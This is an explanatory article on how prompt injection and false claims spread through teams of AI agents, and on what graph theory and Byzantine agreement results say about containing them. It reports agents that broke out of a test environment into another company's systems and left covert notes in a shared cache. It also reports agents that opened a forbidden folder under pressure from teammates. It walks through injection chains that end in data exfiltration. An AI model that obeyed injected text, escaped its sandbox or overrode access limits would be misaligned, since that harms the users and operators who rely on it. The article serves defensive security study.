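# How communication topology and information-flow isolation limit infection between AI agents

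## How agents pass text to one another, and what infection means

AI agents built on language models increasingly work in teams, coordinating by reading one another's text. A team's communication topology is the pattern of who reads whom. Information-flow isolation means restricting what can pass along those links, for instance by allowing only a number or a yes instead of a paragraph. Both matter for security because an outsider who plants a malicious instruction or false claim in text that one agent reads may reach the others through that agent, much as a computer worm spreads from machine to machine.

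An agent is a language model that reads messages, keeps some memory and can call tools. A tool is any program the model operates by writing a request, such as a web search, a mail client or a command line. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, distinguishes agents from simpler uses of a model by their loop: the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. Software around the model turns its output into actions and feeds the results back as new text. Two copies of one model with identical instructions count as two agents because each works from its own history.

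When agent A finishes its part of a job, the software copies A's output into the input of agent B, next to B's standing instructions and any documents B needs. B receives all of this as one long run of text, called its context window. Often an orchestrator agent splits up a task, hands the pieces to worker agents and collects their answers. Reid and colleagues found this arrangement in coding products when they consulted companies in 2026. They had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions, so much of the contact between agents today is unplanned.

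### Why a model can take data for instructions

Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), a redesign that was standard by the 1980s fixed this by giving control signals their own channel. In an SQL injection, which exploits a similar flaw, a visitor types database commands into a web form and a vulnerable program runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the program's command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database engine never interprets the visitor's text as a command.

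In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get a repair like the one for SQL injection. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden sentence telling the model to approve it. The model may comply. The hidden sentence is a prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that the agent obeys although its user never authorised it.

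Developers do label text with role tags, which mark a passage as coming from the user or a tool, and they train the model to give tool text no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models' internal activations preserve these labels. They wrapped identical passages in different tags, so that a simple classifier trained to identify the tag from the activations could learn only the tag's effect. They then applied the classifier to a small open-weight model's activations during a conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, it assigned the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text. The model's internal representation of who was speaking therefore depended on the style of the text and hardly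 at all on the tags.

In one of Ye and colleagues' agent tests, plain injected commands succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. They attribute the low rates to the models' familiarity with known attacks, which would give little protection against new ones, and they cite human testers who succeed nearly every time. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters and role labels are useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

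### The communication graph

If any message may act as a command, it matters who reads whom. The communication graph records this with a node for each agent and a directed edge from A to B when B reads what A writes. An agent that publishes reports but reads nothing can infect its readers but can't be infected by them.

Topology is the shape of the graph. In an example with seven agents, every link works in both directions, so each link stands for two directed edges. The distance between two agents is the smallest number of links a message must cross to get from one to the other.

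In a chain of seven agents, each agent talks only to those next to it in line. The chain has six links, and a message from one end to the other crosses all of them. Linking the two ends makes a ring and cuts the longest distance from six links to three, because messages can go either way round. A tree has one agent at the top, two below it, and two more below each of those. It also has six links, and the longest path, between bottom agents on opposite sides, goes two links up and two down. In a star, six agents talk only to one in the middle. The middle agent, usually an orchestrator, is a hub, meaning it has far more links than the others. In a mesh, every agent talks to every other, which takes 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 links.

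| Topology, seven agents | Links | Longest distance | Agents that one infected agent can reach directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 6 | 6 | 1 at an end, otherwise 2 |
| Ring | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Tree | 6 | 4 | 1 at the bottom, 3 in the middle, 2 at the top |
| Star | 6 | 2 | 1 from the outside, 6 from the hub |
| Mesh | 21 | 1 | 6 |

Chain, tree and star have the same number of links, but infection spreads through them quite differently. An infected agent on the outside of a star can write only to the hub, but if the hub becomes infected, it can write directly to the other five agents.

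The graph also depends on how much of the message history each agent can read. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) ran pipelines of agents under global messaging, where each agent saw the complete history, and under local messaging, where each saw only part of what its predecessors had written. A one-way line of seven agents has six directed edges if each agent reads only the one before it, but 21 if each reads all the earlier ones. With complete histories, an agent in the middle that refuses to repeat a malicious instruction doesn't protect the agents after it, because they can read the original. Under local messaging, a single agent that stays uninfected is enough to stop the attack.

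### From a web page to a privileged agent

The two most important positions in the graph are the entry agent and the privileged agent. An entry agent reads material that outsiders can write, such as web pages or email. A privileged agent can do damage because it has tools that run code, send data or operate devices. A sensible designer gives these roles to different agents, so that the one reading outsiders' text can't use those tools.

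Lee and Tiwari describe how text gets across that gap. An attacker puts an instruction into a web page, and later a user makes an ordinary request that leads the team's web reader to the page. The web reader treats the instruction as one it was given and includes it in its output. A second agent, which manages the database, reads that output, fetches internal records and attaches them to the message. A third agent, which writes and runs code, reads the message and produces a program that sends the records to the attacker. The coding agent never opened the web page, and no single agent needed both access to the records and a way to send them out. Lee and Tiwari simulated this attack with models that are now old, but the route depends on how the agents divide the work, which has not changed.

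Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy, in which a program with authority acts on behalf of someone who has none. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In a team of agents, the rule has to apply to the text's original source, even after other agents have relayed it. The coding agent above read only a message from another agent, but that message contained text written by a stranger.

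A filter at the outer edge of the system does not check the text that agents pass to one another. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) lists three routes for injection that a single chatbot does not have: messages between agents, shared tools, and agents' trust in one another. Injections through tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts on a six-agent test system. This figure comes from a single-author preprint and one system, so it is weak evidence about other teams of agents.

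### Obeying, believing and passing on

The three agents in the web-page case obeyed an instruction. A false claim works differently because the agent only has to believe it. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate failures: mistaking data for a command, and failing to check evidence. In the second, an attacker can change the agent's conclusions by poisoning a few documents, without issuing a command. Fixing the first failure would not fix the second, because an agent that ignored every command on a web page could still copy a wrong dosage from it into a report.

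False claims can spread between agents without an attacker. Reid and colleagues describe cascades in which one agent makes an ordinary mistake and the next accepts it as valid input. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment, one fabrication became a convention that the agents then defended against correction.

An agent may also relay planted text without being affected by it. A summariser that reports "the page asks its reader to forward the customer list" has done its job, but whoever reads the summary may still follow the request. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) separated these cases by putting a unique marker in each injected text and recording whether it reached an agent's input, entered stored memory, passed from there to a second agent, and appeared in an outgoing action. All five models read the injected text in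 every attacked run, so exposure did not predict whether a model would act on it. One of them, DeepSeek Chat, read a poisoned memory record in 24 runs and acted on it in none, but it acted on the injected text in all eight runs where the text arrived in a tool's response. The samples are small and the injected commands were blatant, but the results are enough to show that reading injected text and obeying it should be counted separately.

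Infection is narrower than any of these. It occurs when an injected instruction or false claim makes the agent that reads it pass it on to other agents. An agent that faithfully summarises whatever it reads is not infected, since it would have passed on any text, but it still counts as a route for containment. The definition also excludes an instruction that hijacks one agent and goes no further. *Mind Viruses* (2026), an experiment on ideas that spread between agents in pairwise contact, applies a demanding version of this test, in which agents that have just caught the idea must go on to infect others. A separate language model reads the conversations and the altered files to judge whether each target caught it. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed injections of this kind on 25 September 2026. In OpenAI's simulated environments,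 agents copied the injected text into their own emails and files, and OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation.

### Links that no diagram shows

One of Wang's two agents wrote to a memory store and the other read from it. That counts as a link under the definition of an edge, even though the agents never sent each other a message. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another, including a shared file system, and they note that agents working for different people in one organisation may interact through documents, calendars and code. Seven agents arranged in a star have the 21 links of a mesh if they all read and write one common folder.

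A store also keeps text until an agent reads it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) concerns agents that read a saved task file on a schedule. If an attacker plants text in that file, the model receives it at a later turn without further effort from the attacker. If the agent then posts the text to a shared channel, other agents may read and store it, so the infection can spread without the agent picking a target.

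Agents can open such links themselves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Laurmaa, an engineer at the security company Check Point, recounts in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* that hundreds of these agents had been leaving notes for one another in a shared software cache, which nobody had built as a message board. Laurmaa then tested how teammates' messages affect an agent that reads them. The agent had a task that it could not finish without opening a forbidden folder, and it read scripted updates from ten teammates. Messages insisting that the ban was over lowered the rate of violations from 33% to 11%. Seeing teammates reverse their position raised it, from 44% with no reversals to 98% with eight. The scenario was artificial, and Laurmaa tuned it so that the agent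 started close to undecided. Still, a record of what teammates did swayed the agent when a false claim had not, so a defence that looks only for commands and lies could miss such influence.

Hidden links can also involve outsiders. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* covers a security firm's report of a malicious instruction file in a customer's downloads folder. Websites can drop files into that folder without a click, and coding agents may read them there. The firm could not establish how the file got there and assumed that a browser had downloaded it. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers also gains a link to an unknown agent when a customer uses an agent to communicate with it.

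### Why the number of links is a dilemma

Cutting links between agents seems like the obvious remedy. In their survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) say that network structure, routing rules and shared memory determine how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain.

Links between agents also help a team cope with faulty members. Agents make mistakes, and some may be Byzantine, meaning that they behave arbitrarily and may even tell different neighbours different things. An agent that hears from several independent colleagues has a chance of outvoting a bad one, and classical theorems set the minimum connectivity a network needs for its honest members to agree. In a chain of seven agents, removing the middle one splits the team in two, which helps stop an infection. But if the middle agent lies, it can falsify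 everything one half learns about the other. In a mesh of seven, no agent has that power, although any infected agent can write to all six others at once.

Unreliable agents therefore need many links to reach agreement, but infection is easier to contain when there are few. How well a team can do both depends on which links it keeps and what it lets them carry.

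## How many links agreement needs when some agents lie

Suppose seven agents have to decide whether a software package is safe to install. Each has seen different evidence and starts with a yes or no vote, and one or two of them may be Byzantine. Computer scientists call this problem Byzantine agreement and have studied it since about 1980, with processors instead of language models. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in which loyal generals need a common plan and traitors among them try to prevent one.

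*Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya, 2019) gives three conditions that a procedure must meet to solve the problem for yes-or-no votes. Agreement means that all honest agents give the same answer. Validity means that this answer was the starting vote of at least one honest agent. Termination means that every honest agent decides in finite time. Without validity, a team could meet the other two conditions by always answering no. When the honest agents start out divided, either answer is valid, so validity only matters when they all start with the same vote. They must then decide on that vote, whatever the Byzantine agents tell them.

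The definition of Byzantine agreement doesn't require the agreed answer to be true. If every honest agent read the same poisoned page and voted yes, a perfect procedure would return yes. Byzantine agreement protects honest agents from agents that lie, but it doesn't correct false beliefs the honest agents already hold.

The classical result rests on a few assumptions. Links work in both directions, an agent always knows which neighbour sent it a message, messages arrive within a known time limit, and nobody signs anything. Let n be the number of agents and f the largest total number of Byzantine agents that the designer assumes. Vertex connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal disconnects the graph. (No removal disconnects a mesh, so by convention its connectivity is n − 1.) Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that agreement is achievable if and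 only if f is less than a third of n and less than half of the connectivity. In whole numbers:

n ≥ 3f + 1 and vertex connectivity ≥ 2f + 1

One Byzantine agent therefore requires at least four agents and a connectivity of three. Two require seven agents and a connectivity of five.

### Why a third is too many

*Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (Dolev, 1981) explains the first bound with three agents, each linked to the other two. One agent, the sender, gives its vote to the other two, A and B, who then tell each other what they received. In this broadcast version of the problem, A and B must settle on the same vote, and if the sender is honest, it must be the sender's vote.

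Suppose a sender gives its vote to two agents, A and B, and at most one of the three is lying. A hears yes from the sender, but B reports having heard no. A cannot tell whether B is lying or the sender gave them different votes. If B is lying, the sender is honest and A has to answer yes. A must also answer yes if the sender is lying, because the two cases look the same to A. But in that second case B is honest and has heard no from the sender and a report of yes from A, so by the same reasoning B answers no, and two honest agents disagree. The same problem arises in any larger team of n agents with up to f liars when n ≤ 3f, because the team can be divided into three groups of at most f agents, each acting as one of the three agents above.

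### Relaying a vote along separate paths

In a mesh with enough agents, everyone can cross-check everyone else directly. In other graphs, many pairs have no link, so their messages go through other agents, who may alter or drop them. Dolev's solution uses Menger's theorem, by which a graph has connectivity k or more exactly when at least k vertex-disjoint paths connect every pair of agents. Paths are vertex-disjoint if they share no agents except the two endpoints, and a direct link counts as one path.

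With connectivity 2f + 1, an honest agent can get its vote to any other honest agent as follows.

1. The sender sends one copy of the vote along each of 2f + 1 vertex-disjoint paths.
2. A Byzantine agent sits on at most one of these paths, so f of them can spoil at most f copies.
3. At least f + 1 copies travel through honest agents only and arrive unaltered.
4. The recipient accepts the vote that arrives in at least f + 1 matching copies. A false vote cannot reach that number.

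A Byzantine relay might invent many copies of a message and pretend that they took different routes. Dolev prevents this by making each relay write on the message the name of the neighbour it came from. A relay cannot leave its own name off the route, because the next honest agent writes it down. Every false copy therefore carries the name of at least the last Byzantine agent that handled it, so f Byzantine agents cannot produce more than f copies with separate routes. The agents need to know who belongs to the team but not the shape of the graph, and Dolev proved the same two bounds for known and unknown graphs.

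Any two honest agents can now communicate as if they had a direct link, so the team can run a procedure designed for a mesh. Dolev illustrates it with five agents, a connectivity of three, and a Byzantine sender that tells two of the others yes and the other two no. Each of the four receivers tells the other three what it heard. All four then have the same list of two yeses and two noes, and any fixed tie-breaking rule gives them the same answer. To decide on seven starting votes, the team runs one such broadcast for each agent, and every honest agent then takes the majority of the same list.

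When f is larger, some of the agents reporting what they heard may be Byzantine too, so each report needs its own round of cross-checking, and so on for f levels. Dolev and Strong, in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, proved that no procedure can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds, whatever kind of information the agents exchange. They also reduced the growth in the number of messages from exponential to polynomial. Agents that only filter what their direct neighbours send, without relaying messages, need the network to have a different property, r-robustness. In an r-robust network, for any two disjoint non-empty groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group.

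Language models complicate step 4 because the recipient has to count matching copies, and two honest agents that paraphrase the same finding produce different texts. To get the guarantee, a designer would have to restrict votes to a fixed form, such as a yes or a number, and have ordinary software forward them unchanged.

### Why a connectivity of 2f is not enough

The second bound is less obvious because a connectivity of 2f still leaves 2f separate paths between any two agents. The proof below copies the network and compares what the agents in each copy see, a technique from *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986).

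Take a ring of four agents in the order X, R, Y, T, and let f = 1. Four agents are enough by the first bound, but the connectivity is only two: removing R and T separates X from Y. Suppose that some procedure nevertheless achieved agreement on this ring. Make two copies of every agent, numbered 0 and 1. Copies numbered 0 start with the vote no and copies numbered 1 with yes. Now arrange all eight in one large ring:

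X0 – R0 – Y0 – T0 – X1 – R1 – Y1 – T1 – back to X0

Every agent in the large ring honestly follows the procedure. Each one has the neighbours it expects, since every X sits between a T and an R, every R between an X and a Y, and so on, so none can tell that the ring has more than four agents. Comparing stretches of the large ring with the real ring of four shows what answers they give.

- X0, R0 and Y0 all start with no. They see exactly what they would see in the real ring if T were Byzantine, behaving like T1 towards X and like T0 towards Y. All the honest agents there would have voted no, so by validity these three answer no.
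- X1, R1 and Y1 all start with yes. They too might be in the real ring with a Byzantine T, so they answer yes.
- Y1, T1 and X0 see what they would see in the real ring if R were Byzantine, behaving like R1 towards Y and like R0 towards X. The honest agents there must agree. But Y1 answers yes and X0 answers no.

So the procedure fails in at least one of these cases, and since the argument assumed nothing else about it, no procedure works on the ring of four. Wang and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement in Incomplete Networks*, give the argument for any graph that can be divided by removing at most 2f agents. They split these agents into groups R and T of at most f each, and call the two sides they separate X and Y. The two copies of the graph keep all their links except those between X and T, which instead connect X in each copy to T in the other. The three comparisons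 then work with groups in place of single agents.

In the real ring, the Byzantine agent gives each side a consistent account, and the only other path between the sides might equally be the one carrying false information. Dolev points out that it would not help X and Y to know that the culprit must be one of the two agents between them.

### What familiar topologies tolerate

Chains, stars and trees have a connectivity of one, and rings have two. Guaranteeing agreement with even one Byzantine agent requires three, so none of these topologies can do it, however many honest agents they contain. The guarantee has to hold whichever agent is Byzantine. A star with an honest hub can tolerate a lying worker, because the hub can collect the votes and announce a result. But a lying hub can tell each worker something different, and the workers can't compare what they were told.

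A mesh of seven agents has a connectivity of six and tolerates two Byzantine agents. Tolerating a third would take ten agents. The seven-agent mesh has a few more links than it needs to tolerate two. If the designer removes three of its 21 links, no two of them at the same agent, the connectivity drops to five, which is still enough.

Tolerating one Byzantine agent takes far fewer links. Every agent needs at least 2f + 1 neighbours, since removing all of an agent's neighbours would isolate it. A team of n agents therefore needs at least n(2f + 1)/2 links. For seven agents and f = 1, the minimum is 11, which a ring with four well-placed extra links achieves. A more familiar design uses 12 links, with one orchestrator connected to six workers and the workers also linked in a ring. Adding the ring raises the connectivity from one to three, so the team can tolerate any single Byzantine agent,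 including the orchestrator.

Six agents with three neighbours each can tolerate one Byzantine agent, because a graph of that size always has a connectivity of three. For example, two triangles with their matching corners linked use nine links, while a full mesh of six agents uses 15. In larger teams, three neighbours each does not guarantee a connectivity of three. Suppose eight agents form two groups of four, with every pair in each group linked except one, and the two agents in that pair are each linked to their counterparts in the other group. All eight agents have three neighbours, but removing the two agents with outside links from one group cuts off the other two in that group. The connectivity is therefore two, and the team cannot tolerate any Byzantine agents, although eight agents could tolerate two with enough links.

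### Changing the assumptions

The classical bounds assume that Byzantine agents can alter the messages they relay and privately tell different neighbours different things. Systems that prevent some of this behaviour need fewer links.

| What the agents can rely on | Agents needed | Connectivity needed | Byzantine agents a ring of seven tolerates | Byzantine agents a mesh of seven tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
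| Time limits only | 3f + 1 | 2f + 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Time limits and signatures | 2f + 1 | f + 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Time limits and local broadcast | 2f + 1, each with at least 2f neighbours | 3f/2 rounded down, plus 1 | 1 | 3 |
| No time limits, random choices | 3f + 1 | 2f + 1 | 0 | 2 |
| No time limits, signatures, approximate answers | 3f + 1 | f + 1 | 1 | 2 |

Chains, stars and trees tolerate no Byzantine agents in any of these settings, because an agent in the middle can refuse to pass messages on.

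### Signed messages

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check against the text. The check fails if a relay changes a signed message, so a Byzantine relay can drop the message but can't replace it with a false one. One path through honest agents is therefore enough to deliver the message, and f + 1 vertex-disjoint paths always include one. *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs with Message Authentication* (Vaidya and Tseng, 2026) gives the resulting conditions as n > 2f and a connectivity greater than f.

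Signatures also expose a sender that gives out contradictory votes, because two honest agents can show each other both signed versions. In the broadcast version, with reliable delivery, some procedures tolerate any number of faulty agents, as Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2021) recount in *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting*. A team in which every agent has a vote still needs an honest majority. For example, suppose six agents with f = 3 all follow the procedure, and three vote yes and three vote no. The yes voters must answer yes, because the no voters could be Byzantine agents acting normally, and validity would then require a yes. By the same reasoning, the no voters must answer no. If all six are honest, then honest agents have disagreed even though every signature was genuine.

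A signature proves who sent a message but doesn't show whether the sender was infected. Lee and Tiwari simulated an attack in which an instruction from a web page reached a coding agent through two other agents. Each agent could have signed its messages correctly and the attack would have worked just as well, because an infected agent still has its own key. An infected agent counts towards f like any other Byzantine agent, but f is fixed in advance, and a spreading infection can exceed it.

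Summaries further limit the benefit of signatures. A signature covers an exact text, so an agent that summarises another agent's report has to sign the summary as its own. Readers can check who wrote the summary, but not whether it matches the report. To keep the lower connectivity requirement, the software would have to forward the signed originals as well. But in Lee and Tiwari's pipelines, access to the original messages let an attack get past an agent that had refused to repeat it.

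### When all neighbours hear the same message

Under local broadcast, all of an agent's neighbours receive the same messages from it, as in a group channel without private messages. A Byzantine agent can still lie, but it has to tell all its neighbours the same lie. Khan and colleagues proved that agreement then requires only a connectivity of at least ⌊3f/2⌋ + 1 and at least 2f neighbours for every agent. For f = 1, both minimums are two, so any ring is sufficient.

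Khan and colleagues explain why with a ring of five agents, numbered 1 to 5. Agent 1 sends its vote to agent 4 by two routes, one through 2 and 3 and the other through 5. If the copies match, agent 4 can accept the vote, since only one route can contain a Byzantine agent. If agent 3 alters the copy it forwards, the two don't match and agent 4 can't tell which is correct. But agent 2 is also a neighbour of agent 3 and overhears the altered version, so it reports agent 3 to agent 1. Agent 1 can't know whether the report is true, but either way the one Byzantine agent must be 2 or 3, so agent 5 is honest and agent 1 can trust whatever agent 4 sends through agent 5. Each pair can therefore communicate reliably in at least one direction, and Khan and colleagues generalise this to larger f. Their general procedure needs a number of phases that grows exponentially with f, but if the connectivity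 is at least 2f, another procedure finishes in a number of rounds proportional to n.

The saving depends on the absence of private channels. Khan and colleagues also considered the case where some of the f Byzantine agents can message neighbours privately. If f = 1 and that agent has a private channel, the classical bounds apply again. If f = 2 and one of the two has a private channel, a connectivity of four is still enough, but every agent needs five neighbours instead of four.

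### One-way links

Agents often read a colleague's output without writing back. For such graphs, Tseng and Vaidya (2012) found in *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* that, without signatures, a team still needs at least 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f liars, and each agent must read at least 2f + 1 others. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee that agreement is possible. It is possible exactly when, for every way of setting aside up to f agents and dividing the rest into two groups, one group can reach each member of the other along f + 1 separate paths that start at different agents and avoid those set aside.

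In the simplest example, four agents all read one another, and a fifth reads all four, but none of them read it. With f = 1, the four reach agreement among themselves, and the fifth adopts the answer that most of them report. The fifth agent gets the right answer even though it can't send a reliable message back. This helps containment because an agent that nobody reads can't infect anyone.

In Tseng and Vaidya's second example, fourteen agents can agree even though they are split into two groups and neither group can be sure of getting a message to the other. Each group has seven agents, every agent reads the other six in its group, and f = 2. Only four links run in each direction between the groups, and reliable transmission would take five in one direction.

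Signatures lower the requirement again. Vaidya and Tseng proved that if any set of up to f agents is removed, the rest must contain exactly one group whose members can all reach one another and receive nothing from outside the group. This group must have at least f + 1 members. For f = 1, it is enough that three agents all read one another and a fourth reads two of them. The fourth can accept an answer signed by two different agents, even if one of the two it reads passes nothing on.

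### Without time limits

A time limit lets an agent treat a missing message as a fault and carry on. Without one, it cannot tell a slow agent from one that will never reply. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that every deterministic agreement procedure can then fail to finish, even in a mesh with only one faulty agent.

Random choices can solve this problem. Rabin (1983), in *Randomized Byzantine Generals*, gave a randomised solution that works with or without time limits and finishes in a small expected number of rounds. Wang and Wattenhofer extended randomised agreement to incomplete networks and found that it needs the same 3f + 1 agents and connectivity of 2f + 1 as the classical case. Their agents exchange votes in phases, and an agent that sees no value with enough support tosses a coin. Even in the worst case, each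 phase has at least a 1 in 2^(n − f) chance of bringing all honest agents to the same value. For seven agents, two of them Byzantine, that is 1 in 32, and the probability that the agents have still not finished approaches zero as the phases continue.

A team can also settle for answers that lie within a chosen margin of one another, which may do for a price estimate but not for a decision to run a program. With signatures, Vaidya and Tseng's conditions for this are a connectivity greater than f and, again, more than 3f agents. Signatures don't reduce the number of agents needed, because the f Byzantine agents may never send their votes, so an agent can wait for only n − f. The missing votes may instead belong to slow honest agents, in which case up to f of the votes that arrive may be false. That leaves as few as n − 2f honest votes, which outnumber the false ones only if n is greater than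 3f. Local broadcast loses its advantage here, since according to Wang and Wattenhofer, approximate agreement without time limits or signatures needs a connectivity of 2f + 1 even when all neighbours hear the same message.

A designer can set a time limit and have the software treat late answers as missing. This restores the lower requirements, but an honest agent delayed by a slow tool then counts as one of the f faulty agents. A team built to tolerate one Byzantine agent therefore can't tolerate any while an honest agent is late.

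## Filtering by neighbours, in theory and with language models

In Dolev's procedure, agents relay votes along separate paths and record the route of every message. A simpler approach has each agent look only at its direct neighbours' reports, ignore the most extreme ones and move its own value towards the rest. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) motivates this approach by noting that procedures that reach the connectivity bounds typically assume every agent knows the whole network, which is unrealistic in a large one. An agent that only filters its neighbours' reports doesn't need to know the network, or even how many agents there are.

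*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) works out when such filtering succeeds. Its rule, W-MSR (Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced), uses a local limit on attackers, F, instead of the limit f on the whole team. In this F-local model, no honest agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours, however many there are in total. If F = 1, a team of 100 agents might contain a dozen Byzantine ones, as long as no honest agent is a neighbour of two. Infection fits this model badly because it travels along links. Infected agents therefore tend to cluster, and an honest agent can have more than F infected neighbours while the total is still small.

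### One update with numbers

Each agent starts with a number, such as an estimate of a price. In every round, an honest agent does the following.

1. It collects its neighbours' current numbers.
2. Among the numbers larger than its own, it drops the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Among the numbers smaller than its own, it drops the F smallest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
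4. It takes a weighted average of its own number and those that remain, and this becomes its new number. Equal weights will do.

Suppose F = 1 and an agent with the estimate 50 hears 44, 48, 53, 57 and 500 from its five neighbours. It drops 500 and 44 and averages 48, 50, 53 and 57, which gives 52. A plain average of all six numbers would have been about 125. The agent also drops the honest report of 44, because it doesn't know who is lying. If the liar had said 56 instead of 500, the agent would have dropped 57 and kept the lie, giving a new estimate of 51.75. The false report would do little harm in that case because it falls between honest estimates.

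The filter removes any number above every honest estimate. An agent would keep such a number only if it had dropped F others at least as large. Those would also be false, so the agent would have F + 1 Byzantine neighbours, which the model rules out. The same argument applies to numbers below every honest estimate. Honest estimates therefore stay within their initial range on any graph.

Attackers can still choose where in that range the team ends up. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents and made the one with the most links malicious. When the others used plain averaging, the malicious agent pulled them outside their starting range and kept them from agreeing. W-MSR prevented both, but the malicious agent could still bring the team to any value inside the range by holding that value from the start. This gives an attacker a lot of influence when the honest agents' starting values are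 far apart.

W-MSR also gives only approximate agreement, since the estimates get ever closer without necessarily becoming equal.

### Two groups that never agree

Whether the honest agents converge depends on the graph, but the graph's connectivity is the wrong measure to use. For example, suppose eight agents form two groups of four. Each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one counterpart in the other. This graph has a connectivity of four. Dolev's procedure needs only three to tolerate one Byzantine agent, so it would work here.

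Suppose all eight agents are honest and run W-MSR with F = 1. One group starts at 0 and the other at 10. Each agent in the first group hears three 0s and one 10, and drops the 10 as extreme. Each agent in the second group drops its single 0 for the same reason, so no agent ever changes its value. LeBlanc and colleagues give a version for F = 2, also with two groups of four, in which each agent has two links to the other group and the connectivity is five.

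No agent in the example hears from enough outsiders at once. Separate paths help when agents relay messages, but a filtering agent counts only its direct neighbours. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced r-robustness, which requires that, of any two disjoint groups, at least one contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its group. Each agent in the example has exactly one neighbour outside its group of four, so the graph is only 1-robust.

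Adding one link between the groups makes the graph 2-robust. The agent at either end of the link then receives values from two agents in the other group. It discards one and moves towards the other, and the rest of its group follows. If all agents are honest, the team agrees. But if the agent at one end of the new link is Byzantine, it can report 0 to one group and 10 to the other. Each honest agent then has at most one honest neighbour in the other group, and the honest agents again fail to agree.

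### The exact conditions

For Byzantine agents, W-MSR therefore succeeds if and only if the graph of honest agents alone is (F + 1)-robust. This is enough because, if we group the honest agents with the highest numbers and those with the lowest, the definition guarantees that some agent in one of the two groups has at least F + 1 honest neighbours outside its group. If that agent is in the high group, those neighbours all have lower numbers. It drops at most F numbers below its own, so at least one of theirs stays in its average and lowers it. If the agent is in the low group, its number rises in the same way. Repeating this closes the gap between the highest and lowest numbers.

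A designer doesn't know in advance which agents will be honest. Removing up to F neighbours from every agent lowers robustness by at most F, so making the whole graph (2F + 1)-robust is enough. LeBlanc and colleagues showed that 2F-robustness is not always enough. They also studied attackers that must send all their neighbours the same message, which is the local broadcast setting of Khan and colleagues.

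| What attackers can do | Limit on attackers | Condition for W-MSR to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Tell neighbours different things | F in total, or F per neighbourhood | Exactly when the honest agents' graph is (F + 1)-robust; a (2F + 1)-robust whole graph is enough |
| Tell all neighbours the same thing | F in total | Exactly when the whole graph is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust |
| Tell all neighbours the same thing | F per neighbourhood | (2F + 1)-robust is enough; (F + 1)-robust is necessary |

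A graph is (r, s)-robust if, for any two disjoint non-empty groups of agents, either every member of one group has at least r neighbours outside it, or at least s agents across the two groups have at least r neighbours outside their own group. In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) used a computer to check the proof of the condition in the middle row. They found that the original theorem was imprecise about its quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"), but the result held.

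A graph of n agents can be at most ⌈n/2⌉-robust, and a mesh reaches that limit, so a mesh of seven is 4-robust. This is less than the 5-robustness required by the (2F + 1) rule when F = 2, but the mesh still meets the exact condition because any five of its agents form a 3-robust mesh. A mesh of seven therefore tolerates two Byzantine agents under W-MSR, as it does in the classical theory.

Sparser graphs are less resilient. An orchestrator with six workers who are also linked in a ring can tolerate any one Byzantine agent if the agents relay messages. With W-MSR, it tolerates a lying worker but not a lying orchestrator. Suppose three adjacent workers hold 0, the other three hold 10, and the orchestrator sends each worker its own number back. Each worker at a boundary receives one differing number and discards it, so the two groups never agree. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for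 Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes the stronger requirement as a trade-off for an algorithm that takes few resources to run. In return, the limit on attackers applies to each neighbourhood rather than to the whole team.

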